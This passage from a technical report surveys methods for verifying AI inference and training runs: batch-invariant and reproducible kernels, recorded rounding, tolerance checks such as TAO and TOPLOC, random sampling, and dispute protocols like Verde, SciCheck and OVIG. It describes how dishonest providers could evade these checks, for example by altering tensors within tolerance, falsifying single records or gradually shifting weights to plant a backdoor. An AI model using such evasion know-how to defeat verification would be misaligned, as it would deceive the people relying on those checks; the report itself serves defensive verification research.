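| Source | What was measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | about 20% of throughput |
| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | about 61.5% of throughput |
| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | SGLang's faster version | about 34% |
| *LLM-42* | 11 requests, one of which needs repeatable output | 56% of throughput |
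| *CoRun* | serving with batch-invariant kernels | up to 74% of throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's deterministic mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

The first two rows give different figures for the same kernels, and both figures are second-hand. Xin and colleagues' numbers are more informative because they compare several methods on the same large models and GPUs. They suggest that most of the slowdown comes from using one slow kernel for everything, and that batch invariance itself adds little.

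Even so, some verifiers may not want batch-invariant kernels. A government that suspects hidden computation may want the output to depend on batch size, which these kernels prevent. Cankaya therefore suggests that the parties could require kernels that are sensitive to whatever the verifier cares about. With standard kernels this would work only some of the time, since Cankaya found in tests that batch size had no effect on the output for long prompts.

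### One order for all GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different bits on different GPU models. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operators that add in the same order on every GPU. In matrix multiplication, a GPU can compute the entries of the result in any order and in parallel, because no entry depends on another. Within each entry, one thread adds the terms from first to last. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

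The table shows how much longer models took with RepOps than with standard PyTorch, both in float32:

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning) |

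The overhead is lowest for large matrices, because they have enough entries to keep the GPU busy. For 256 × 256 matrices, it was around 200%.

The real slowdown is larger than the table suggests. RepOps supports only float32, because GPUs follow the floating-point standard less consistently in 16-bit formats. Most language models run in 16 bits, largely because tensor cores are much faster at that precision. But tensor cores add several products at once in an order that is built into the chip and differs between GPU models, so operators that must add in the same order on every GPU can't easily use them. The training run by Donaghy and colleagues, which also used operators that agree across hardware, ran at about a fifth of normal speed.

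The version of RepOps that Arun and colleagues tested also guarantees matching bits only when each party uses a single GPU. If they used several, they would have to agree on how to divide each operator and in what order to combine the pieces.

An emulator puts the extra work on the verifier, who replays only a sample of the computation, whereas RepOps slows down everything the prover runs. Emulation or replay on the same hardware is therefore better for inference on a known GPU model. RepOps makes more sense when many parties with different GPUs have to check each other, which is the situation Verde was designed for.

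### Recorded rounding decisions

An earlier method lets the trainer and the auditor each add numbers in their own order. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), both compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each operation. Differences between GPUs first appear in the lowest bits, so rounding normally erases them.

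Rounding fails to give the same bits when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if results are rounded to whole numbers, the trainer's GPU might compute 2.4999 and the auditor's 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor also rounds down and gets 2.

Copying every rounding decision would cause a different error. If the trainer computes 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who computes 1.9999 and also rounds down gets 1. So the trainer records nothing when a result is close to a whole number, and the auditor rounds to the nearest whole number as usual.

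Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Switching on the software's deterministic settings had not been enough on its own.

According to Arun and colleagues, training GPT-2 this way takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal and requires storing 18 MB of rounding decisions per step, which would be 1.8 TB for 100,000 steps. They also object that the differences aren't guaranteed to stay in the lowest bits. And since the auditor copies the trainer's choices, a dishonest trainer can partly influence the result. The auditor can limit this by rejecting any recorded choice for a value that isn't near a rounding boundary.

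This method's main weakness today is that it needs extra precision. Training in 16-bit formats is fast because it avoids 32-bit arithmetic, which this method would reintroduce. Fixing the order of addition has become more practical.

### The backward pass

Atomic additions are much more common in training than in inference. In attention, the gradient for each query is a sum over all the keys. *DASH* (2026) explains that kernels spread the keys over the GPU's processors to save time, so each processor computes part of every query's gradient. Conventional kernels combine these parts with atomic additions. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that such kernels produced the same bits from run to run for at most 8% of the tensor shapes tested.

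*TurboPairFormer* (2026), which concerns protein-folding models, lists three ways to fix the order:

- The processors take turns and add their parts in a set order, which can leave some of them waiting.
- One processor computes the whole gradient for a group of queries, so there is nothing to combine.
- Each processor saves its part separately, and a later step adds the parts in order. Nobody waits, but this takes more memory and an extra pass over the data.

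DeepSeek-AI uses separate storage for attention gradients. In mixture-of-experts layers, several GPUs may also write to the same memory on another GPU, so DeepSeek-AI fixes the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sending GPU its own space.

The overhead of deterministic execution has fallen so far that it is hardly an obstacle. In the backward pass, the deterministic modes of the attention kernels FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 take 24% and 19% longer, respectively, than the normal modes. FoldAttention uses a sum that gives the same result in any order, and a full training step with it for a Llama model with 1 billion weights took within 0.5% of the usual time. Three training runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights.

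Reinforcement learning combines both problems, because inference software generates the text and training software then trains the model on it. Xin and colleagues found that when standard training software recomputed the probabilities of the generated tokens, only 1.0% to 47.7% of them matched bit for bit. When both sides used the same kernels and fixed values, all of them matched, and a complete training step took at most 1.18 times as long.

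### Finding the first tensor that differs

Two training runs that should be identical can still drift apart, and engineers then need to know where it began. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, describe a system that the company ByteDance uses for this. It compares a suspect run with a reference run in four steps:

1. Both runs start from the same saved state. Engineers fix the random seeds, the order of the data, the choice of kernels, and the order in which GPUs combine their results.
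2. A short trial of each run identifies operators that both have in common, such as attention blocks. The kernels inside an operator may differ, but the tensors between operators should be the same.
3. During the full runs, a small kernel computes a 32-bit fingerprint of the tensors that enter and leave each operator.
4. The system matches up the two logs and reports the first operator whose fingerprints differ.

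In one case, a run on about a thousand GPUs produced an unusual gradient after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days looking for the cause without success, but with OpGuard they found it in 15 minutes. The cause was a bug in a seven-year-old PyTorch kernel that occasionally let threads interfere with each other and corrupt a few numbers. OpGuard also located the fault in the other 19 production failures that engineers used it on.

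This required exact comparison. When Zhou and colleagues removed the controls from the first step and accepted differences of up to 10⁻⁵, the system located only 10 of the 20 faults exactly.

Fingerprinting every operator made training take 1.78 to 1.94 times as long, and skipping simple, trusted operators reduced this to between 1.25 and 1.44. The fingerprint XORs all the numbers in a tensor together, so it misses rearrangements (3 ⊕ 5 and 5 ⊕ 3 are both 6) and pairs of identical changes, which cancel out. Zhou and colleagues accept this because accidental errors rarely follow these patterns. As with CJC-Lang's checksum, a dishonest prover could exploit the weakness, so a verifier would need cryptographic hashes, which would probably take more computation.

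Engineers usually found 2 to 10 harmless mismatches at first on a new model. Some were in unused padding, for example, which a canonical form would leave out.

Faulty hardware can also cause a mismatch. OpGuard found 21 machines that silently computed wrong results, even though all of them had passed the manufacturers' health checks. A prover with such a machine could follow every rule and still publish a record that no correct replay will match. A single mismatch therefore shows that the recorded result is wrong, but the verifier needs more evidence to conclude that the prover cheated.

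## What if the replayed numbers differ slightly?

A verifier with a different GPU model or different software may compute slightly different numbers, and therefore unrelated hashes, even if the prover was honest. Rounding every value before hashing does not solve this, because a few values nearly always lie so close to a rounding boundary that a slight difference makes them round the other way.

The prover and the verifier then round in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of 2.4999 and 2.5001. This is rare for any one value. If the two machines' results differ by 0.0001, both parties round to the nearest 0.1, and values are equally likely to fall anywhere within a rounding step, the chance is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. But the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 values for each token, and the hash changes if even one of them rounds differently. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶,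 or about 98%.

Coarser rounding doesn't help enough. To reduce the failure rate for 4,096 values to 1%, the parties would have to round to multiples of about 40. Most correct values would then round to zero, and so would most false ones.

Srivastava and colleagues still saw mismatches after rounding from 64 bits to 32. About 20 to 25 values per training step, fewer than one in ten million, rounded differently on the auditor's GPU, so their auditor has to copy the trainer's rounding decisions. Dropping five more bits removed the mismatches in their two models, but a model that already runs in 16 bits has no such spare bits to drop.

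A hash that tolerates small differences can't solve the problem either. It would have to give the same value for any two tensors that differ by less than some tolerance. Anyone could then turn the correct tensor into any other tensor in steps smaller than the tolerance without changing the hash, so every tensor would have the same hash.

### Comparing values instead of hashes

The alternative is to hash the prover's exact values and compare the values themselves later. Suppose the prover's GPU computes h1 in the small network as (3.0001, 5.9998), and the prover records the hash of those bytes. The check then has three steps:

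1. The prover reveals h1. The verifier hashes it and compares the result with the record, which must match exactly.
2. The verifier replays f on x and W1 and gets (3, 6).
3. The verifier measures how far apart the two tensors are and accepts h1 if the difference is within an agreed tolerance.

Jin and colleagues measure the difference with relative L2 error, which is the length of the difference vector divided by the length of the tensor. Here the difference is (0.0001, −0.0002), which has length 0.00022, and h1 has length 6.7, so the error is about 0.003%.

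The hash in step 1 prevents the prover from adjusting h1 after learning what the verifier computed. It no longer determines whether h1 is correct, because a prover who had recorded (3, 6.0002) would also have passed.

When the verifier checks g, it should start from the prover's h1, not its own. Otherwise, it would carry the difference in h1 into h2, and the differences would build up. Jin and colleagues found that the error grew with the number of layers and training steps that the verifier replayed in one go.

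In a bitwise replay, the verifier needs only a hash to check an output, but if the replay allows a tolerance, the verifier needs the output tensor itself. The prover therefore has to store the tensor or be able to recreate it exactly. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculated in *TOPLOC* that, for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, storing just the last layer's output for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes.

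Tolerances also don't work for token choices. If two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can make the verifier pick a different one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes that the rest of the text can then diverge completely, so the verifier has to keep its replay aligned with the recorded run. The simplest way is to feed the recorded tokens to the model, as Cankaya did, and compare the tensors at each position.

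### How large a difference is acceptable?

Yao and colleagues use two kinds of tolerance in TAO, one derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and the other measured on real GPUs.

The first starts from the fact that float32 rounds each result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a program adds n numbers one after another, the total error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

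This bound assumes that every rounding goes in the worst possible direction. If rounding errors are independent and average to zero, they partly cancel, and TAO's probabilistic bound replaces n − 1 with 4√(n − 1). The error then stays within the bound with at least 99.93% probability.

For 4,096 numbers of size about 1, some positive and some negative, the worst-case bound is about 1 and the probabilistic bound is about 0.06. For more complicated operators such as softmax, TAO combines the bounds for each internal step. It doesn't carry bounds from one operator to the next, which would be impractical in a deep network.

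Exceeding the probabilistic bound isn't quite proof of fraud. If the bound holds with 99.93% probability for each entry, about three entries in an honestly computed tensor of 4,096 could still exceed it. Real errors are usually far below the bound, so this is unlikely to matter much in practice.

The measured tolerance comes from running the model on several types of GPU:

1. Run the same 50 inputs on each GPU type and save the output of every operator.
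2. For each pair of GPU types, calculate how much each entry differs, both in absolute terms and relative to its size.
3. Sort these differences and note their percentiles, such as the median and the 99th percentile.
4. For each percentile, take the largest figure from any input and any pair of GPUs, and multiply it by three for safety.

The model's owner publishes these thresholds along with the hashes of the weights and the graph, so nobody can change them during a dispute.

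With percentiles, the same thresholds can apply to tensors of different shapes. Percentiles also limit how many entries can be far off. Suppose the threshold is 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the median and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the maximum. A prover who shifts every entry by 10⁻⁵ stays below the maximum threshold but exceeds the median threshold.

Once a dispute has narrowed to one operator, an output outside the theoretical bound counts as false. If the output is within the bound, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the measured thresholds. This second check is stricter, but it relies on the calibration and on most of the committee being honest.

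### How well did TAO's tolerances work?

Yao and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100 GPUs. They measured TAO's overhead on four models and tested it against attacks on all of them except the image generator Stable Diffusion.

For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. In Qwen3-8B, for example, most measured errors were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². For the image classifier ResNet-152, the measured errors and the bounds were both around 10⁻⁵. The measured errors didn't grow systematically from the first operators to the last.

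In the attack tests, a dishonest prover altered intermediate tensors within the tolerance to make the model give a different answer. The table shows the highest success rate in any group of tests:

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bounds | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case bounds | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The measured thresholds still stopped every attack when Yao and colleagues made them three times as loose. They also caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. But the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day for a service with a million daily requests.

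In the attacks, a capable adversary usually could not force an arbitrary answer, but one might still change the answer when the model's top two choices are nearly tied. For Qwen3-8B, even the easiest group of target tokens was on average about 18 points behind the model's first choice in the scores used to compute probabilities. The failed attacks closed this gap by an average of 0.77 points, or 4%. That would be enough to change the answer if the second choice had at least half the probability of the first, which is common in ordinary text. A rule agreed in advance for near-ties, as Yao and colleagues suggest, would have to cover gaps of about 0.77 points.

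The tests also covered only one answer at a time, while a chatbot may choose thousands of tokens in a conversation. They used float32 with the software's deterministic settings on, which keeps differences between honest runs small.

### The problem with 16-bit formats

Most language models run in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, which can round a number by up to 0.4%. Its rounding is about 65,000 times as coarse as float32's, so results from honest runs differ more and the tolerance has to be wider.

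Jin and colleagues compared honest errors with the smallest changes that could alter a model's output. In bfloat16 the two often overlapped, so no threshold could reliably separate them. In float32, honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than in bfloat16 and well below every harmful change the researchers found. They recommend float32 as the minimum for checking inference. They also note that a provider who must answer a customer within seconds has little time to work out a harmful change, but they treat this as a practical obstacle, not a guarantee.

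*The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested TAO and three other checks on bfloat16 models with 27 to 31 billion weights. Changes small enough to be tolerated could ruin the output, although random changes of the same size did almost no harm. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and check, the check never identified the responsible machine. TAO's 0% result therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to 16-bit models, but a tolerance check can still catch accidental errors and cruder cheating.

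Checks of training look safer. In Jin and colleagues' tests, planting a backdoor required changing the weights by far more than the honest error, even in bfloat16. But small changes could add up over a long run, because the verifier replays each part from the weights the prover recorded. If a prover shifted the weights by 0.001% in the same direction at each of 10,000 steps, the total shift would be 10%. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1%. The verifier should also check whether the differences from many steps point in the same direction.

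### TOPLOC: keeping only the largest values

TOPLOC saves storage by recording a small part of one tensor, the output of the model's last layer. Every 32 tokens, it keeps only the 128 values with the largest magnitude.

Large values are the most reliable to compare, because many small values come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. When Ong and colleagues recomputed 2,000 responses with Llama-3.1-8B, the bfloat16 exponents (the power of two each value is near) matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

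The record also has to show where in the tensor each value was. Storing 128 positions and values separately would take 768 bytes, so TOPLOC combines them into a polynomial. For two values, 5 at position 2 and 11 at position 4, the line P(x) = 3x − 1 passes through both points, so the prover can store the coefficients 3 and −1 instead of four numbers. The verifier recomputes the tensor, finds its own two largest values, and puts their positions into P. If they are at positions 2 and 4, it gets back 5 and 11 and can compare them with its own values. If it finds one at position 3 instead, P gives 8, which is unrelated to the tensor and usually won't match the verifier's value.

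With 128 values, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC calculates them in integer arithmetic, so the encoding itself causes no rounding errors. It also replaces each position with its remainder after division by a number chosen separately for each record so that all 128 remainders differ. Storing this number takes two more bytes, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

Keeping the full output for all 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes, about 1,000 times as much. A factor of 32 in this reduction comes from using only one of the 32 tokens. TOPLOC needs about 3.3 gigabytes for the 100,000 requests that would have needed 6.7 terabytes. Creating the record adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token for a 13-billion-weight model. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the verifier can process all the recorded tokens in one pass.

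The verifier accepts the record if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close where the exponents match. Ong and colleagues found a clear gap between honest and dishonest runs:

| What differed between prover and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | at most 20 |
| attention kernel | at most 28 |
| hidden instructions added to the prompt | at least 67 |
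| model | at least 125 |

Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos was easy to detect. A model that ran in bfloat16 when the prover had claimed float32 failed the mantissa check every time. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from these same experiments, so the result is weaker evidence about new models and hardware than it seems.

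TOPLOC is weaker at detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues say that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference is narrow, and that TOPLOC may only distinguish the two when the GPU and attention kernel are the same. Slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes are also hard to detect, and Ong and colleagues did not test compression of the key/value cache. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization.

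TOPLOC also can't show how the prover chose the tokens. A small model could have written the text, as long as the large model processed it afterward to produce the record. The record covers only 128 values, so it can't replace a tensor's hash in the computation graph. To replay an operator from the middle of the network, a verifier needs the complete input tensors and something that binds all their entries.

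### Tolerance or exact replay?

The main advantage of a tolerance is that the prover can use ordinary kernels on different types of GPU. TAO's deterministic settings added only 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, whereas RepOps, which gives identical bits on every GPU, made inference take at least 58% longer in Arun and colleagues' tests. However, a new GPU or software version can push honest results outside the thresholds, and the owner then has to recalibrate them.

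A check that tolerates small numerical differences will, by design, miss some changes. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) acknowledges this about its own check, which treats any difference within the calibrated error budget as floating-point noise. Widening the tolerance to cover more hardware also lets a dishonest prover make larger changes without being detected.

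Tolerating small differences is usually acceptable for a customer who mainly worries that a provider is serving a cheaper model, because replacing the model changes the numbers far more than switching GPUs does. It is much less acceptable between rival governments, or wherever a single altered answer could do serious damage. Exact replay is better in those cases if the verifier can get the same type of GPU or emulate it, especially now that repeatable kernels are much faster.

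The parties don't have to choose between exact and approximate comparison in advance. If the prover hashes the exact bits and records the GPU model, software versions and batch sizes, a verifier with different hardware can compare the values within a tolerance. Another verifier can later replay any suspicious part on matching hardware and check it bit for bit. Rounding the values before hashing would rule out this exact check, because many different tensors would then match the same hash.

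## How much must be replayed to catch a false record?

Replaying everything at least doubles the cost of a computation, so a verifier usually replays a random sample. Suppose a prover has committed to one record per request, and a share p of the records is false. Each draw misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so the chance that k draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier draws 300 at random to replay, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 draws work as well for a billion requests as for a million. A 95% chance takes about 3/p draws, where p is the fraction of records that are false, so the verifier needs 3,000 draws if 0.1% are false.

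If only one record in a million is false, 300 draws have a 0.03% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would have to replay 950,000 of the million records. Sampling can therefore limit how much a prover cheats, but it offers almost no protection against a single forged answer.

The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes a false record. If a tolerance check detects only half of them, 300 draws have a 78% chance of catching a prover who falsified 1% of its records. False alarms also add up. If one honest record in 1,000 fails its replay, a sample of 300 honest records has a 26% chance of containing at least one failure. Bitwise replay largely avoids both problems.

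### Commit first, draw second

The prover has to publish a root over all its records before it learns which ones the verifier will draw. Otherwise it could compute only those records honestly.

The draw also can't depend on the root alone, because the prover could then search for a favorable draw, just as it could search for a favorable seed. A prover who falsified 1% of its records has a 5% chance of passing a check of 300 records, so it would need only about 20 tries. *OVIG* therefore adds public randomness that appears only after the prover has posted its commitments.

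### What a sample of inference costs

Cankaya estimates the computation needed by a verifier who draws 50 batches of 64 requests, where each request averages 6,000 tokens. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, replaying these 3,200 requests takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. If 0.1% of all requests were false, the formula gives a 96% chance of drawing at least one.

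Three server CPUs could do that much arithmetic in a day. According to Cankaya, a larger sample, with 500 batches and 100,000 tokens per request, would need 275 CPUs running at peak speed. At the 60% of peak used for the smaller sample, it would need about 460. Emulating a GPU's rounding multiplies these numbers by at least ten, giving a range of roughly 30 to 4,600 CPUs. That is still very few CPUs for checking a large AI service.

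However, the 96% holds only if the false requests are scattered across many batches. If a prover instead ran the wrong model for a few minutes, whole batches would be false. The 3,200 requests would then amount to only 50 independent draws, and the chance of catching the prover would fall to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 5%. The verifier could take one request from each of 3,200 batches, but with standard kernels it has to replay a full batch to check one request, so this would take 64 times as much computation. With batch-invariant kernels it could replay each request alone, and the wider sample would take no more computation than the original one.

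### Sampling inside a single run

A verifier can also check a small part of one run. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to every intermediate number of the run, and the verifier then follows one random path from the output back to the input. In the small network, such a path could look like this:

1. The verifier starts at y = 12. The prover opens h2 = (12, 0) and W3, and the verifier checks that 12 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 12.
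2. The verifier picks the first entry of h2 at random. The prover opens h1 = (3, 6) and the first column of W2. The verifier computes 3 × 2 + 6 × 0 = 6, which dropout doubles to 12.
3. The verifier picks the second entry of h1. The prover opens x = (1, 2) and the second column of W1, and the verifier checks that 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6.

The verifier computes one number per layer along a path and needs only the roots for the weights and the run. The path always includes the late layers and ends at an input that the prover can't change. Checking isolated numbers would be simpler, but two similar models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass.

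For the language model Llama-2-7B, committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds. The data for one path came to about 3.4 MB, roughly half of it weights, and checking them took 12.44 milliseconds. When the researchers substituted the base version of the model for the chat version, the difference showed on every path they tested. They also tried to forge intermediate numbers that would fit the correct weights, and none of about 3.5 million paths through these forgeries came close to passing.

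The protocol is much weaker against a prover who makes one small change. If the prover falsifies a single number in a layer of width N, a random path has at most a 1/N chance of passing through it. Llama-2-7B's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, so the chance is about 0.02%. By the sampling formula, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. At 3.4 MB each, those paths total 42 GB, about three times the size of the model. The paper leaves protection of language models against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. Its protocol is more useful for catching a provider who regularly serves the wrong model, because even a modest chance of detection per request adds up over thousands of requests.

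### Searching for the first disagreement

A training run with 100,000 steps and 5,000 operators per step performs 500 million operations on tensors. If only one is recorded falsely, replaying a sample will probably miss it, but a second party who has done the same training can find it with certainty.

Suppose two trainers start a 100,000-step run from the same weights and report different final hashes. A referee asks both for their hash after step 50,000. If the hashes match, the trainers diverged later. Otherwise, they diverged at or before that step. Each answer halves the range, so 17 rounds are enough to isolate one step (2¹⁷ is 131,072). Another 13 rounds isolate one of the 5,000 operators in that step. The referee then runs only that operator.

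Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, does not halve the range. It asks for many hashes at once, because even a hundred of them take up only about 3 KB. With 100 checkpoints per round, a dispute over 100,000 steps could go like this:

1. Both trainers send the hashes they saved every 1,000 steps. The referee finds that they agree at step 37,000 and disagree at step 38,000.
2. Both rerun these 1,000 steps and send a hash for every tenth step. This narrows the dispute to ten steps.
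3. Both rerun the ten steps and send a hash for each one, which identifies the first disputed step.
4. For that step, both send the hashes of all the graph's nodes, about 160 KB for 5,000 operators. The referee checks that each list produces the Merkle root from stage 3, then finds the first node that differs.

With 100 checkpoints per round, the trainers repeat about 1% of the training. With 20, they would repeat about 5% but need less storage. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model in 32-bit precision, the weights alone take up 640 GB for 20 checkpoints and 3.2 TB for 100. Trainers who use the Adam optimizer need about three times as much space because they also store its state.

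What the referee does next depends on how the two nodes differ:

- **The operator or its connections differ.** The referee compares both versions with the client's model.
- **An input hash differs.** If the input is a weight from the start of the step, the referee asks for a Merkle proof, which only the honest trainer can provide. If it comes from an earlier operator, the trainers have already agreed on that operator's output hash, so the referee looks it up.
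- **Only the output hash differs.** The referee gets the input tensors and runs the operator.

Arun and colleagues estimate that running a single operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. The client could therefore act as referee on an ordinary computer.

Verde depends on at least one trainer being honest. If both trainers return the same wrong model, there is no dispute, and if they return different wrong models, the referee will still accept one of them. Arun and colleagues recommend choosing trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a data center. Honest trainers must also get bit-identical results, so Verde uses RepOps. The client has to pay for the training at least twice.

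### Disputes without identical bits

In TAO, by Yao and colleagues, honest parties can get slightly different numbers, so comparing hashes wouldn't locate the fault. A challenger who reruns a request and gets a result outside the measured thresholds can open a dispute. In each round, the prover divides the disputed part of the graph into several slices and commits to the tensors that enter and leave each one. The challenger recomputes the slices in order and names the first whose output is outside the thresholds. That slice becomes the disputed part for the next round, and a party that misses a deadline loses the dispute.

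For the language model BERT-large, reaching a single operator took about 11 rounds with 2 slices per round and about 3 rounds with 12 or more. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices, because more would make each message larger without saving much time.

With two slices, the challenger's computation during a dispute came to between 0.39 and 1.24 passes through the model. The expected amount is about one pass, because the challenger recomputes roughly half the graph in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The actual amount varies because some operators take much more computation than others.

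TAO also needs someone honest to check results, because even a wrong result becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period. Besides voluntary challenges, Yao and colleagues propose random audits and a deposit that the prover loses if it is caught cheating. If challenges and audits together cover 5% of results, a cheating prover is caught one time in 20, so the deposit has to be more than 20 times what the prover saves by cheating once. This can deter a company that wants to save on computing costs, but not a prover for whom one false answer is worth more than the deposit.

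Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by first searching for the earliest wrong step, as Verde does, but they have not tested this.

### What a training checkpoint must contain

To replay part of a training run, the verifier needs everything that the next step depends on:

- the weights
- the optimizer state
- the random state, including any that determines how training examples are cropped or flipped
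- the position in the data, meaning which batches come next
- the step number, if the learning rate changes during training

Leaving out the optimizer state, for example, changes the first step of the replay, because many optimizers continue partly in the direction of earlier updates. Suppose each update is the learning rate times the sum of the current gradient and 0.9 times a value stored from earlier updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of 1 and a stored value of 1, the weight moves by 0.019. A verifier who starts with a stored value of 0 moves it by 0.01, so an honest record fails the check.

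The verifier checks a segment by loading the checkpoint at its start, training for the recorded number of steps and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. In Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme based on this idea, the trainer logged checkpoints and the data used between them, and the verifier reran part of the training. Researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could forge a log that passed with less work than honest training.

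### SciCheck: random segments of a small run

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to scientific work. The trainer first publishes the data, architecture and settings. During training, it commits to the checkpoints with one Merkle root per epoch (one pass through the data). The verifier then replays 10 randomly chosen 50-step segments.

Some GPU kernels can give slightly different results each time they run, so the check allows a tolerance. The verifier divides the distance between the replayed and committed end weights by the distance the weights moved during the replay. If the weights moved by 10 and the two sets of end weights are 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. A forger who skips the training and commits the starting weights as the end weights has an error of 100%.

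Nguyen and colleagues tested forgers who trained for only part of the run and reused their last real checkpoint for the rest. The sampling formula predicted the results fairly well:

| Share of the run that was fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Most of the excess in the first row was due to unlucky draws. The verifier would need to replay 29 segments to catch 95% of runs in which 10% of the segments were fabricated, which would take about one to four seconds for these models. The check also caught every run in which the trainer had flipped gradient signs or corrupted the training data throughout. A trainer who tampers with just one segment is much less likely to be caught, because the verifier has only a 1.5% to 12% chance of drawing that segment, depending on the length of the run.

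SciCheck also compares gradient statistics with those from an independent training run by the verifier. With this run, verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as repeating the training, while replaying the 10 segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. The statistics hardly seem worth the extra work. Comparing them can't expose a fabricated run that copies genuine statistics, and the replays alone did at least as well as the full system for all three types of model. SciCheck also uses the verifier's run to set the tolerance, but a much shorter run would probably be enough, and bitwise replay would need no tolerance.

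The tolerance can be very loose. For the image classifier, whose kernels weren't repeatable, it ranged from 5% to 84%. In one case, the verifier drew a 50-step segment whose last 15 steps were fabricated. The segment passed because its error was 58% and the tolerance was 65%. The full system also rejected 4.4% of honest runs of this classifier, but none of the other two types of model. All the models had at most about 500,000 weights, and the forgers didn't adapt their records to the check.

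Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the design. To save storage, the trainer learns after each epoch which segments the verifier has drawn and deletes the others. Once all 10 draws have appeared, it knows nobody will check the rest of the run. One remedy is to draw each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer can't infer anything about later draws from earlier ones. The other gap is that the segments don't have to fit together, so a trainer could commit to segments from one run and hand over the model from another.

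### OVIG: fewer checkpoints, longer intervals

*OVIG* closes both gaps. The provider commits to a single sequence of checkpoints, in which the checkpoint that ends each interval also starts the next. The first checkpoint must match the agreed starting model, and the last must match the model the client receives. The draw happens only after the provider has committed to the whole run, so the provider must keep every checkpoint until then.

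Long intervals between checkpoints keep storage manageable. For a run of a million steps that trained 25 million weights of the language model Qwen3-4B, storing a checkpoint after every step would take 91 TiB. Storing one every 2,000 steps takes 46 GiB, a reduction by a factor of 1,996. These figures are for an optimizer that stores no state. Adam would need about three times the space.

A committee replays the chosen intervals on its own GPUs. It then computes the gradient at its own end point and at the provider's, using the same batch, and checks whether the differences stay within percentile limits. The researchers set these limits by repeating honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The committee compares gradients rather than the final weights themselves because the learning rate and other parts of the update can shrink the traces of tampering in the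 weights.

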